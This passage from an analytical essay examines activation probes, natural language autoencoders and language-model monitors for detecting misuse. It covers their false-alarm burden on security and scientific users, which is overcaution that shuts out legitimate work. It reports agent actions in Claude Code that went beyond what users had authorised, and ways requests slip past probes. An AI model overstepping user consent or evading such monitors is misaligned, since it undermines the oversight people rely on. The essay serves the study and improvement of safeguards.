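This weakens the claim that such a probe detects the model's judgment of the user's intent. When the labels are just A and B, the instruction gives no criterion for choosing between them, so any connection with malice has to come from the request itself and the examples used to train the probe. Asking the model to classify a message may simply lead it to gather information about the whole message at one position. That information could include purpose, topic and style, and a probe can use whatever separates its training labels. David and Fomin compared the malicious prompts in every dataset with one shared pool of harmless prompts, so the two groups could differ in purpose, topic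 and style.

The named criterion did have some effect. At a 1% false-positive rate, the labels "malicious" and "benign" caught more malicious prompts than "A" and "B". David and Fomin treat this as a noisy result at a single threshold. A more direct test would apply both instructions to matched requests on the same topic. If the model assesses purpose when asked about malice, the meaningful labels should clearly outperform "A" and "B" on those requests.

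McKenzie and colleagues (2025) left the input unchanged and trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, those that could lead to serious harm, passing uncertain cases to a language model. Stakes differ from purpose, since someone who describes chest pain and asks whether to call an ambulance is in a high-stakes conversation but has an innocent aim. David and Fomin report that McKenzie and colleagues' probe caught 43% of the relevant cases at a 1% false-positive rate, and their best language-model monitor about 55%. If such cases were as rare as the malicious requests in the earlier example, more than 99% of the flags from either monitor would be wrong.

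A provider could combine Tillman and Mossing's method, which changes what the model computes, with McKenzie and colleagues' method, which adds a second assessment. But neither method supplies facts about the user that are missing from the conversation.

### Translating activations into text

A probe gives a score without an explanation, so it is hard to tell whether it flagged a request for its purpose or its subject. Tools that translate activations into ordinary language might help. Anthropic's interpretability team also wants to examine activations because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which means a monitor that reads only their text may miss more. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The team is mainly concerned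 with misbehaviour by the model, not by its users.

One tool that translates activations into text is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ(z) of the original activation. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

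FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²) / (variance of h)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The tool's descriptions included traits of users that the text implied, such as occupation. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker, though little in the message supported that inference. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

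A description can reconstruct activations well and still omit purpose. In the malware and cooking example, the activations lay at +3 or −3 on the topic axis and at +1 or −1 on the purpose axis. With equal numbers of all four kinds of request, topic contributes a variance of 9 and purpose a variance of 1. A description that gave only the topic would therefore have an FVE of 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, higher than the real autoencoders achieved, but it would lack the information about purpose that a misuse monitor needs.

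The descriptions can also contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these errors usually fit the general theme of the text. A description of a passage about a historical dynasty, for instance, might include a king whom the passage never mentions. Similarly, a description of a user's request could correctly identify malware as the subject but include a made-up plan to attack someone. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, but a mistaken assumption about the user could also recur.

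Writing each description also requires running a full copy of the model, so this kind of monitor loses most of a probe's savings in compute unless a provider uses it selectively. It may be more useful for investigating why a probe flagged certain requests than for deciding whether to refuse them.

### Costs to legitimate users

An average false-positive rate does not show which users are wrongly flagged most often. The preferred Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests but 6.7% of harmless security requests. If harmless security requests made up 20,000 of a million legitimate requests, the probe would wrongly flag 1,340 of them and 6,860 of the others at these rates. Security requests would then account for 16% of the false alarms despite being only 2% of legitimate requests.

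The effect is larger still for one person who sends many requests. If errors are independent, someone who sends 50 security requests has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 30% for 50 ordinary coding requests. The 97% figure is probably too high for typical security work, because the test requests were chosen for resembling attacks. On Schwarz's matched pairs, however, broadly trained probes blocked most of the legitimate requests.

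Developers partly choose this distribution of errors. When setting thresholds, the Gemini researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as false alarms on harmless security requests, and they describe occasional errors on those security requests as acceptable. This makes sense for a service whose users mostly don't do security work, but it subjects defenders to more of the false alarms.

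Scientists face a similar problem, since Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. To treat a patient, a toxicologist may need to know how a nerve agent affects the body, and a refusal could delay care. The published results for these systems don't give a separate false-alarm rate for medical users, so the extent of this harm is unknown.

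The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the system responds. A second check may add only a delay too short for the user to notice, and Claude Code's agent can continue its task after a mistaken warning. A refusal ends the exchange, and repeated refusals may drive defenders to a service with fewer safeguards.

### Choosing requests for a check with more context

The case for probes is strongest when they flag requests for closer examination instead of deciding how to handle them. A provider can then set a low threshold and accept many false alarms, as long as the next check corrects most of them. Requests that the probe misses, perhaps because of typos or because the user split the task across sessions, never reach that check.

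More computation alone may not correct the false alarms. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that starts with a linear score and, if the result is uncertain, adds terms for combinations of two or more coordinates of the activation until the result is clear. This improved accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe for some kinds of harmful prompt, and most prompts needed little extra computation. But every stage predicts a dataset's harmfulness label from the same averaged activation, so the later stages can find more complex patterns in the text but get no new evidence about the user.

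A language model does not necessarily wrongly flag fewer legitimate requests than a probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% of the harmless security requests, more than twice the preferred probe's rate, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 6.7%, the same as the probe. If the probe wrongly flagged a defender's request and the provider sent it to Flash with no further information, Flash might well flag it too.

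Anthropic checks Claude Code's actions with a language model that compares what the user has asked for with what the agent is about to do. A fast first stage blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, and a second stage that reasons about the flagged cases reduces this to 0.4%. However, in a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has asked for changes to some proposed code, but has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

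That system protects users from their own agent, whereas a misuse monitor would have to judge the user. The comparison still suggests that it is harder to tell whether an action is authorised than whether it is dangerous, even for a language model that can read the user's instructions.

A check on misuse would therefore need evidence from outside the request. For the malware investigator, this could include a verified account at a security firm, a record of the client's permission, or earlier work on the same break-in. The probe could flag both the investigator's request and the attacker's because both concern malware, and the check could then let the investigator's through. An attacker might still steal a verified account or forge the client's permission, so the provider would have to decide how much proof to require before giving help that could cause serious damage.
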